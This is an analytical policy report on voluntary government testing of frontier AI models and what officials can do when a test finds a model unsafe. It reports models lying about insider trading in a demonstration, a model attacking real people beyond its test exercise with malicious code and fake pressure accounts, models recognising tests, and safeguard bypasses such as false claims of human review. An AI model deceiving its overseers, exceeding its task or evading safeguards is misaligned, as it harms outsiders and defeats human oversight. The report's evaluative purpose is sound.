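# When Voluntary Testing Finds an AI Model Unsafe: What Regulators Can Do

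## What voluntary testing is and where accountability stops

In voluntary testing, a developer lets a government body or an outside evaluator examine an AI model although no law requires it. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, which happens before the developer offers the model to the public or to customers. The testing concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Testers look for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and tell the developer what they found. The United States and Britain both run government centres for this work, but neither centre can stop a model's launch.

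Suppose a testing centre finds that an unreleased model can give serious help with a cyberattack. Given a company's network as a target, the model finds the weak points, writes code to exploit them and moves from one machine to the next with little guidance. The developer plans to launch in ten days. An official at the centre can urge the developer to delay, but the official's next step is not obvious if the developer thinks the risk is tolerable or expects a competitor to launch something similar next week.

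A real model has shown a capability like the one in this example. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Mythos, a model from the developer Anthropic, and found that it could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The attack would take people about 20 hours. Unlike the developer in the example, which wants to release its model, Anthropic had itself decided against a general release and shared Mythos with a selected group, so the case did not test whether the government could have stopped a launch.

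### Who tests, and what they see

The American tester is a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), focused it more on the commercial potential of AI. In 2026 its name changed again, to the current title of its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also studies foreign models and is industry's main point of contact in government.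 None of its listed tasks involves restricting a model.

The centre's leadership was unstable in 2026. White House officials pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the head of NIST would fill in. In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said officials at the centre were reporting informally to a White House office. An American official with a bad test result might first have to work out who is in charge.

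UK AISI is larger and more stable than CAISI. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and now reports £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. UK AISI also studies more kinds of risk. Besides cyber misuse, it examines whether models behave as their developers intend, whether they could copy themselves or evade control, and how they might sway people's views.

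UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes four main methods:

- Automated question sets give a broad but shallow picture of what a model can do.
- Red-teaming puts experts in front of the model to probe its abilities and break its safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and account checks that limit what users can get from it.
- Uplift studies compare what people can do with the model against what they can do with an ordinary web search.
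- Agent evaluations let the model make plans and use tools, to see how far it gets alone.

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do related work. For Britain's 2023 AI summit, Apollo built a simulated trading firm, put a language model in charge of the portfolio and had a "colleague" pass it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it when its manager asked. This was a demonstration in a toy setting, and UK AISI warned against using it to estimate how likely such behaviour is in the real world. Independent evaluators have no official standing, and can examine an unreleased model only if the developer or a government partner lets them.

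Government testers often get access that customers never will. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing without safeguards shows what a model can do at all, while testing with them shows how hard it would be for a malicious user to get at those capabilities. In early British tests, basic prompting broke some models' safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

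### From the 2023 commitments to the May 2026 agreements

The arrangement grew out of the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, announced on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. They also agreed to release model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only when they intended to and after considering the security risks. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The commitments included no penalty and no promise to hold back a model that did badly in testing.

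That November, at the summit where Britain launched its institute, governments and leading companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. At another summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to identifying, assessing and managing AI risks.

The US government gained formal access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on 29 August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a memorandum of understanding with each company. The memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would work with its British counterpart to offer feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. The two institutes jointly evaluated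 Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December.

On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then renamed CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government can take part. UK AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft the same day.

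Between 2023 and 2026, more developers took part and testers got deeper access, but what happens after a bad result changed much less. NIST still listed "voluntary product improvements" among the things the agreements support. Coverage is also incomplete, because the five developers in NIST's announcements do not include Amazon, Inflection or Meta, which signed the 2023 commitments, or the Chinese companies whose models CAISI has assessed.

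### A testing body is not a regulator

Voluntary government testing of an AI model differs from drug approval. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens that helps to show how. Outsiders must be able to observe what an organisation does, and a competent body must be able to make the organisation justify itself and impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration meets all three conditions for medical devices. It can order new labels, issue recalls and withdraw permission to sell.

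A testing body can do much of the observation that accountability requires, and it may get some of the justification, since developers discuss results with testers. But it cannot impose consequences. UK AISI has said from early on that it "is not a regulator", does not aim to designate any system as "safe", and is not responsible for developers' release decisions. CAISI is in much the same position. According to Transformer, nobody at the frontier companies or elsewhere in the federal government is legally obliged to listen to it.

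Voluntary testing can still lead to fixes. Anthropic patched flaws that earlier work with CAISI had exposed, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Testers had got past the model's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by swapping characters in the text. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, but did not credit CAISI with finding any. A testing body's influence therefore seems to depend more on staff and money than on legal power.

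There is also an argument for keeping testers and regulators apart, which is that developers might submit fewer models to a tester that could ban them. Ball and Frazier think developers will share models voluntarily because they fear bad publicity after an attack and a mandatory regime, but may stop if cooperation leads to leaks. The argument seems right for developers who want to fix what the testers find, but separation does little about the developer that intends to launch in ten days regardless.

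### The possible remedies

A remedy is anything someone does about an unsafe model. Before launch, every remedy below is physically possible, regardless of who has the right to order it. After launch, the options depend largely on where the weights are. If the model runs only on servers the developer controls, the developer can still change it or switch it off. Once outsiders can download the weights, they can run copies on their own machines, outside the developer's control.

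| Remedy | What it involves | Public, on servers the developer controls | Weights available for download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Retrain the model or strengthen its safeguards | Possible | New copies only; old copies keep working |
| Delay | Postpone the launch | Too late, except for a wider rollout or the next version | Too late |
| Restricted access | Limit the model to vetted users, or remove some functions | Possible | Not for copies already downloaded |
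| Withdrawal | Stop offering the model | Possible, though any harm done remains | The developer can stop distributing it, but copies survive |
| Disclosure | Warn other agencies, network defenders or the public | Possible | Possible |
| Penalty | Fine or otherwise sanction the developer | Possible if a law provides for it | Possible if a law provides for it |

Even a fix made before a model's weights are released may not last. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but it might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training that anyone with the weights can do.

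The institute also found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, keeping one closed model off the market would give defenders several months to prepare before open-weight models match its cyber skills.

Few remedies remain when a developer is outside the system altogether, as with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI and UK AISI tested it together in July 2026. It trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability, but its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development", in a passage quoted by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask how the department planned to keep future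 Chinese releases from causing cyber incidents. Disclosure was the only remedy in the table that the two institutes could carry out themselves, and they disclosed their findings.

Disclosure can embarrass a developer, but it can also help others protect their systems. Ball and Frazier describe how CAISI could pass a cyber finding to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect American networks. If CISA's director judged that a specific significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could draw on an existing fund to help states, companies and others check and repair their systems. The model would still launch on day ten, but those who received help would be somewhat better prepared.

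### Four gaps

An accountability gap exists when people know about a problem but nobody has both the duty and the power to act on it. In voluntary testing, the gap has four parts, and a law or contract can close one and leave the rest open.

The threshold gap is the lack of any agreed point at which a model counts as unsafe. The official in the example thinks the model gives "serious help"; the developer may reply that it is only slightly better than what attackers already have. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice". The US government has since worked on a standard, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that officials had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. The June 2026 executive order behind the standard relies on a classified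 cyber threshold. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government uses this threshold to choose which models it asks to see before release. Choosing models to review is different from deciding which ones are fit to launch.

Testing alone obliges nobody to act on a result, even if both sides agree that it is alarming. The developer can keep to its release schedule. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, from November 2024, called the companies "ultimately responsible" for the safety of their models. That fairly describes who makes the decision, but it gives officials nothing to enforce. The government's duties are also unclear. Transformer noted that no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, so it is hard to say what the centre would be failing to do if it filed the result and took no further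 action.

Voluntary testing also does not by itself require the developer or the tester to tell anyone else about a finding. UK AISI shares results with companies, national security partners and other governments, but it publishes only a selection of them and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help others do the same.

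The American silence seems less carefully thought out. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the centre was no longer publishing its research at all, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That is slightly overstated, as NIST has continued to post draft guidance and news of Chinese models such as GLM-5.3. The missing reports seem to be mainly those on American models, which are the ones the agreements cover.

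The last gap is in authority. Somebody may need to compel a developer who refuses, and the testing body cannot. Ball and Frazier argued in May 2026 that the administration as a whole probably lacked the legal power even to make developers submit to vetting. The Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that June, so Washington has some power to compel developers, whatever its legal footing, but the testers do not hold it. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

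## Deciding whether a test result justifies action

Even an official with full power to stop a launch would first have to decide whether the test result justified doing so. That depends partly on whether the testers found a dangerous capability, safeguards that fail, or harmful behavior that nobody asked for. A remedy that works for one of these problems can be useless for another.

### What "unsafe" can mean

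A dangerous capability is something the model can do that would cause severe harm in the wrong hands, like the network attack in the example. Developers can't easily train such a skill away without losing something useful, because a company's own security team wants the same skill to find and repair weak points. A better response is to restrict access by letting vetted defenders use the model first and delaying the general release while they patch their systems. Warning other agencies also helps, and Britain already has the links to do this. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with UK AISI on cyber threats.

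When safeguards fail, users can reach a capability the developer meant to block. The obvious remedy is to fix the safeguards and test again, delaying release if the fix won't be ready in time. Before asking for this, the official needs to know how hard the bypass was. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, states that testers could bypass every system's safeguards in some way, but that the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. If any bypass counted as a failure, no model would pass. A bypass also matters much less when the model can't do anything very dangerous.

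A model can behave harmfully without a malicious user. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. The model targeted real people outside the exercise. In the worst case, according to UK AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

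Screening users' requests would probably not have prevented the attack on outsiders, since nobody had requested it. Retraining the model, removing its internet access, or adding a monitor that can halt it mid-task might prevent such attacks. A developer could also launch the model as a chatbot and hold back the version that acts on its own.

In discussions with the official, a developer may respond to a capability finding by promising stronger safeguards. That is a decent response if the model will stay on the developer's servers, but a poor one if the developer plans to publish the weights, because fine-tuning could undo the safeguards.

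### What the Mythos test measured

UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5, is a good example of a capability finding. The institute had long used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across several machines.

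The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. Claude Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack three times, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

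The network was an easier target than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It also drew no strong conclusion from the model's failure on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers.

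A result like this seems strong enough for the official to warn defenders and ask for restricted access, but it would not support a claim that the model could break into a major bank. Some outside evidence also suggests that Mythos Preview is unusual. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines scores on cyber tests into a single index and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025.

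By December 2026, weak defences explained less of the models' success. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. However, a setup error had given the model a head start, and there was still no security team watching. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American think tank RAND, calls for tests that include active defenders, and UK AISI has said it will build some.

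### Checks before acting

**Which version did the testers examine?** Developers keep changing a model until launch, and often afterwards. After its first Mythos report, UK AISI received a later version of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave this stronger version to the organisations with limited access. An official who relied on the first result would have underestimated the model that people were using. Officials can also overestimate the danger if the developer has fixed the problem since the test. The official should ask the developer to identify the launch version in writing and, if it differs from the tested version, have the key test run again.

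The official needs results from tests with the safeguards on and with them off. The testers switched off the cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy runs. Those results matter if somebody steals the weights or finds a reliable bypass, but they do not show that a member of the public could use the released product to break into a company. A test with safeguards on may miss an ability that a more patient attacker could reach.

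**How long did the test run?** A model that fails a task may have run out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 frontier models much larger token budgets than usual on seven sets of tasks. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On a software engineering benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models tested were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens.

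UK AISI sometimes limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates the models' abilities. Scores from such tests are useful for following a trend but are a bad basis for concluding that a model is safe.

Testers can also run out of time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They describe three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, but have little information about how the developer built it. At the middle level, they can see some of its internal workings. At the highest, they can examine everything and train the model further themselves. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the highest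 level may be suitable when a release decision depends on the result, which is the official's situation.

An average of 22 steps out of 32 doesn't tell an official what to do without a threshold that connects the score to a harm, such as "can take over a small company network without human help". Mythos Preview crossed that threshold, but the evidence available in April 2026 didn't show whether it would have crossed one for well-defended networks. It is much better to write the threshold down before testing, because afterwards the developer will be tempted to raise it and a worried official to lower it.

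**Did the result repeat?** McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two independent runs, so a single lucky success was not enough. Mythos Preview's three completions in ten attempts meet that standard but give only a rough estimate of its success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The newer version's improvement from three completions to six could therefore have been luck. Its success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never finished, is more convincing evidence of improvement.

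An official shouldn't demand a high success rate before acting, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Alarms on a real network would lower that chance, because a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

### When the test changes the score

Repeating a test doesn't help if the test itself is misleading. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much test conditions can affect results. The main study covered six leading models and 60,112 scored evaluations of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Each model answered both directly and through three kinds of scaffolding, the software around a model that organises its work.

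Two of the scaffolds changed average measured safety by less than two percentage points. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. Much of the drop seems to have occurred because the software usually left out the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. The effects also differed widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce cut Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

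A smaller experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Changing the format moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the question sets. Gringras attributes this to measurement, including the different scoring methods for the two formats, and not to any change in how safe the models were. Open-ended questions made models look less biased and less sycophantic, but lowered their scores on a general knowledge test. Gringras concludes that a single combined safety score should not decide whether a model launches.

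None of the study's questions involved catastrophic risks, so the official can't simply subtract 20 points from a cyber result. A completed network attack is also harder to explain away than a questionnaire score. The study is most relevant to findings about safeguards and behaviour, where the result often depends on how someone classifies an answer. For those findings, the official should ask for a test of the model inside the software customers will use.

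AI models now often consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave worse in ordinary use, so a clean result is less reassuring.

A developer might use the same fact to dismiss a bad result, by arguing that the model thought it was only attacking a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that defence. The researchers recreated the July incident in simulated conditions and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in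 models from other developers. They advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's written reasoning mentions a simulation.

### What a failed test implies

If the result passes these checks, the official still has to ask how likely the model is to be dangerous and whether a delay would do more good than harm. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

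If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 80 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones. A flagged model then has a 47% chance (80/170) of being dangerous. The test clears the other 830 models, 20 of which are dangerous, so a cleared model still has about a 2.4% chance of being dangerous.

Now suppose that delaying the launch costs $200 million, counting the developer's lost sales and what users lose by waiting. With a 47% chance that the flagged model is dangerous, the delay is worthwhile if it would avert more than about $425 million in harm from a dangerous model. Several US laws and bills define catastrophic damage as more than $1 billion, so a delay that prevented one such incident would easily be worthwhile, even though the model is slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

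The answer depends heavily on how common dangerous models were to begin with. The table changes only that number.

| Share of models that are dangerous (illustrative) | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | Delaying a flagged model pays if it averts more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% | $2.7 billion |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | $425 million |
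| 30% | 77% | 8.7% | $258 million |

An official can't look up which row applies, but can often rule one out. The 1% row might suit a minor update to a familiar model, but it would be a strange choice for a model that is months ahead of the trend in cyber skills.

A second test can help a lot. In the 10% row, for example, another team might run a different test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. If that test also flags the model, the probability of danger rises to 88%. If it clears the model, the probability falls to 16%, and a delay pays only if it averts more than about $1.2 billion. With ten days left before launch, a second test that takes four days needn't delay anything. But the gain depends on the tests making independent mistakes, because two tests with the same setup error may both be wrong.

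Intervening usually prevents only part of the harm a model could do. Holding back one model may prevent very little if a competitor releases a similar one a week later. A delay prevents more if defenders use the time to patch their networks, or if the developer uses it to fix the safeguards.

### Who has to prove it

Officials and developers may agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about the launch. When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. People disagree about whether the developer should have to show that the model is safe or the government should have to show that it is dangerous.

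The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that they control the evidence. They have the model, their own test results and the knowledge of how they trained it. Outside testers depend on the access they are given, and Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access makes testers miss real dangers and raise false alarms. If the government must prove danger, a developer can improve its chances of avoiding action by giving testers five days and very little information. Requiring the developer to prove safety gives it a reason to give testers more access. Developers also collect the revenue from an early launch, while other people suffer most of the damage from a cyberattack. Deeper access risks leaks and takes staff time, but Charnock and colleagues think secure interfaces and practices from other industries can probably address both problems.

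The best argument for putting the burden of proof on government is that safety is hard to prove. A tester can demonstrate a capability with a few successful attacks, but no number of failures shows that the model lacks it, since a larger budget or a better method might have succeeded. A strict demand for proof of safety could therefore block every advanced model, including those that defenders want. A loose demand might be worse than none, because if the choice of question format can move a score by up to 20 points, a developer can look for the format that gives the best score and present the result as proof. Flagged models may also be harmless, as more than half were in the worked example, so it seems reasonable to expect a government that halts a company's product to explain why.

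Both sides can overlook the standard of proof. If the government must show that a model is more likely dangerous than not, the official who estimates a 47% chance of danger cannot stop the launch, however large the possible harm. Moving the burden to the developer under the same standard changes nothing, because the model has a 53% chance of being safe. If the developer must instead show safety with 99% confidence, even a model that passed the test falls short of the standard, because it has only a 97.6% chance of being safe.

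A better arrangement would probably split the burden of proof. The testers would first have to show a specific, repeated result on the version the developer plans to launch. The developer would then have to justify launching anyway, for instance by letting the testers attack the finished safeguards. The proof required should also depend on the remedy: a two-week delay needs less evidence than a permanent withdrawal, because a mistaken delay does much less harm.

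Under a purely voluntary arrangement, nobody formally carries the burden of proof, but in practice the official has to convince the developer, often with less information than the developer has.

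## What the testing agreements allow after a bad result

If the developer isn't persuaded, the official can check what the company agreed to when it handed over the model. In the United States, NIST has announced testing agreements with five developers but does not appear to have published their text, so the public has to rely on its press releases. Britain has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none of them covers what happens after a bad test result.

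### The British memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), UK AISI's parent department, agreed all three memoranda in 2025. They mostly cover economic growth, science and the use of AI in public services, with a few sentences at most on testing.

In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides undertake to continue their research on AI capabilities and security risks through Anthropic's existing partnership with UK AISI. The terms are vaguer in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), where cooperation on security risks "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute.

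Google DeepMind promised the most. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information about emerging security risks and signs that AI progress is accelerating. But the memorandum doesn't define priority access. An official couldn't tell from it whether testers should get a model three days or three months before launch, or whether they should get a version without safeguards.

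All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Google DeepMind's runs for 36 months and has no procedure for leaving early, but either side can stop cooperating without breaching a contract. It has a rule on personal data but none on publishing test results or keeping them confidential.

The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda refer to existing partnerships with UK AISI, so more detailed testing terms may exist, but those terms do not appear to be public. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a memorandum between Google DeepMind and the institute on foundational safety research. That research may be valuable, but it wouldn't help much with a launch in ten days.

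In describing its work, UK AISI says it gives developers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". This disclaimer protects the institute if a model it has tested later causes harm. A developer can also easily answer a bad result by pointing to the disclaimer.

### What NIST has disclosed

The memoranda that NIST announced in August 2024 and the agreements of May 2026 cover testing before and after release. According to NIST, experts from other agencies also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security.

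Neither announcement includes a minimum testing period, rules on publication or a procedure for leaving. The agreements may include all three. The Trump administration renegotiated the two older agreements, so the terms can evidently change under a new administration.

With these gaps in mind, the table sets out what each tester may do after a bad result.

| May the tester... | United States | Britain |
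|---|---|---|
| delay the launch? | No public sign of any such right | No, the developer makes the release decision |
| publish the finding? | Unclear; the centre used to publish reports, but officials told it to pause them | In part; UK AISI publishes selected results and restricts proprietary, sensitive or security-related information |
| tell other agencies? | Yes, at least those that take part in the testing | Yes; national security partners and foreign counterparts receive findings |
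| warn customers? | No public provision | No public provision |

Telling other agencies is the most useful thing the official can do without the developer's help. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes this as part of the daily routine in Britain. In the United States, it is less certain that officials can tell agencies outside the testing, because the agreements may contain nondisclosure terms.

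Customers fare worst under these agreements. If testers find that a new model's safeguards fail, officials have no clear right to tell a bank that plans to build the model into its software on launch day. A cyber agency could warn companies about a type of attack without naming the model, but this would help the attackers' targets more than the people about to buy the model.

### The June 2026 order

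President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a testing route separate from the centre's agreements. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Under the order, officials develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect government systems, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The government later used its role in approving customers to restrict models.

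The 30 days run up to the developer's planned release of the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. If the partners get the model four weeks before everyone else, government testers could start as early as 58 days before the public launch, a big improvement on the ten days in the example. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offers three days still complies with the order.

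Even 30 days may be too short for a worrying model. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early post on its methods, the British institute described three levels of testing:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- A round with more manual work, which follows if the first results are concerning, takes one to two weeks.
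- The deepest round, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies of human users, can take several weeks.

Testers who worked through these in order could take two to four weeks to reach the deepest round. The window might then close just as they started the most informative tests.

The order attaches no consequence to a bad result. A developer whose model counts as "covered" has no duty to delay it, and the government has no deadline for responding. The order's section on frontier models explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws, but the official can't use this order to stop a launch. The classified tests measure only cyber capabilities, so giving serious help with a biological weapon wouldn't make a model "covered".

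It is also unclear whether an official at the centre would run the review. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, and they consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through the head of NIST. The order does not mention the centre.

Another part of the order may be more useful to the official. It instructs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with volunteers from the AI industry and critical infrastructure to find software flaws, check them and distribute patches. If a test shows the model exploiting a flaw in widely used software, the clearinghouse might get it patched even if the developer refuses to delay the launch.

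### A finished framework that nobody can read

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework, and they met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government was inviting developers to take cybersecurity assessments and that talks on the next steps were under way.

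After officials met leading technology companies at the White House on 4 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan would leave out cheaper open models. This could spare small developers a burden they can't bear. However, leading open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months in cyber skills. Depending on where officials set the cost threshold, an exempt model might soon match one that the government had thought worth a month of testing.

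In September a coalition from the left and right called for the AI review framework to be published. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and no public version appears to have come out by early December.

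Officials have a decent reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is much less clear. Attackers would learn little from knowing how long a review lasts or whom officials tell about a bad result. But a developer outside the preview can't prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't read, and officials have no published rule to cite when a company insists on launching.

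### Flaws that developers fixed

Testers have gotten flaws fixed despite weak terms. In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI worked together on the security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. That September, NIST (2025) reported that both companies had described "concrete security improvements" resulting from the work. The flaws Anthropic fixed seem to include the bypasses that SecureWorld described.

Neither institute says publicly that its role includes approving fixes, so the companies presumably decided for themselves that their repairs were good enough, whether or not the testers tried the attacks again.

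This matters less when the tester and the developer want the same thing. A company gains nothing from a safeguard that users can bypass, and it may be able to fix one without delaying the launch. A dangerous capability is harder to address, because the effective remedy may be to hold back the product. The known fixes mainly concern safeguards, so they are weak evidence that voluntary testing would persuade a reluctant developer to delay a launch.

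### The case for voluntary access

Still, these repairs are a good reason to value voluntary access. The US government gained formal access to two leading developers' models 13 months after the first White House commitments, without waiting for Congress. Testers can also change their methods as models improve, whereas a test written into law might be out of date before it took effect.

Developers may be more candid when a bad result can't be used against them. A company's lawyers might resist handing over a model without its safeguards if the recipient could fine the company or ban the product. When a developer cooperates, its engineers can also help work out whether a successful attack was due to a fault in the model, a filter or the test itself, and they can use the details of the attack to improve the safeguards.

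The AI Security Institute says the science of testing is too immature to certify a model as safe. If so, a compulsory pass mark might make customers more confident in a model than the evidence justifies.

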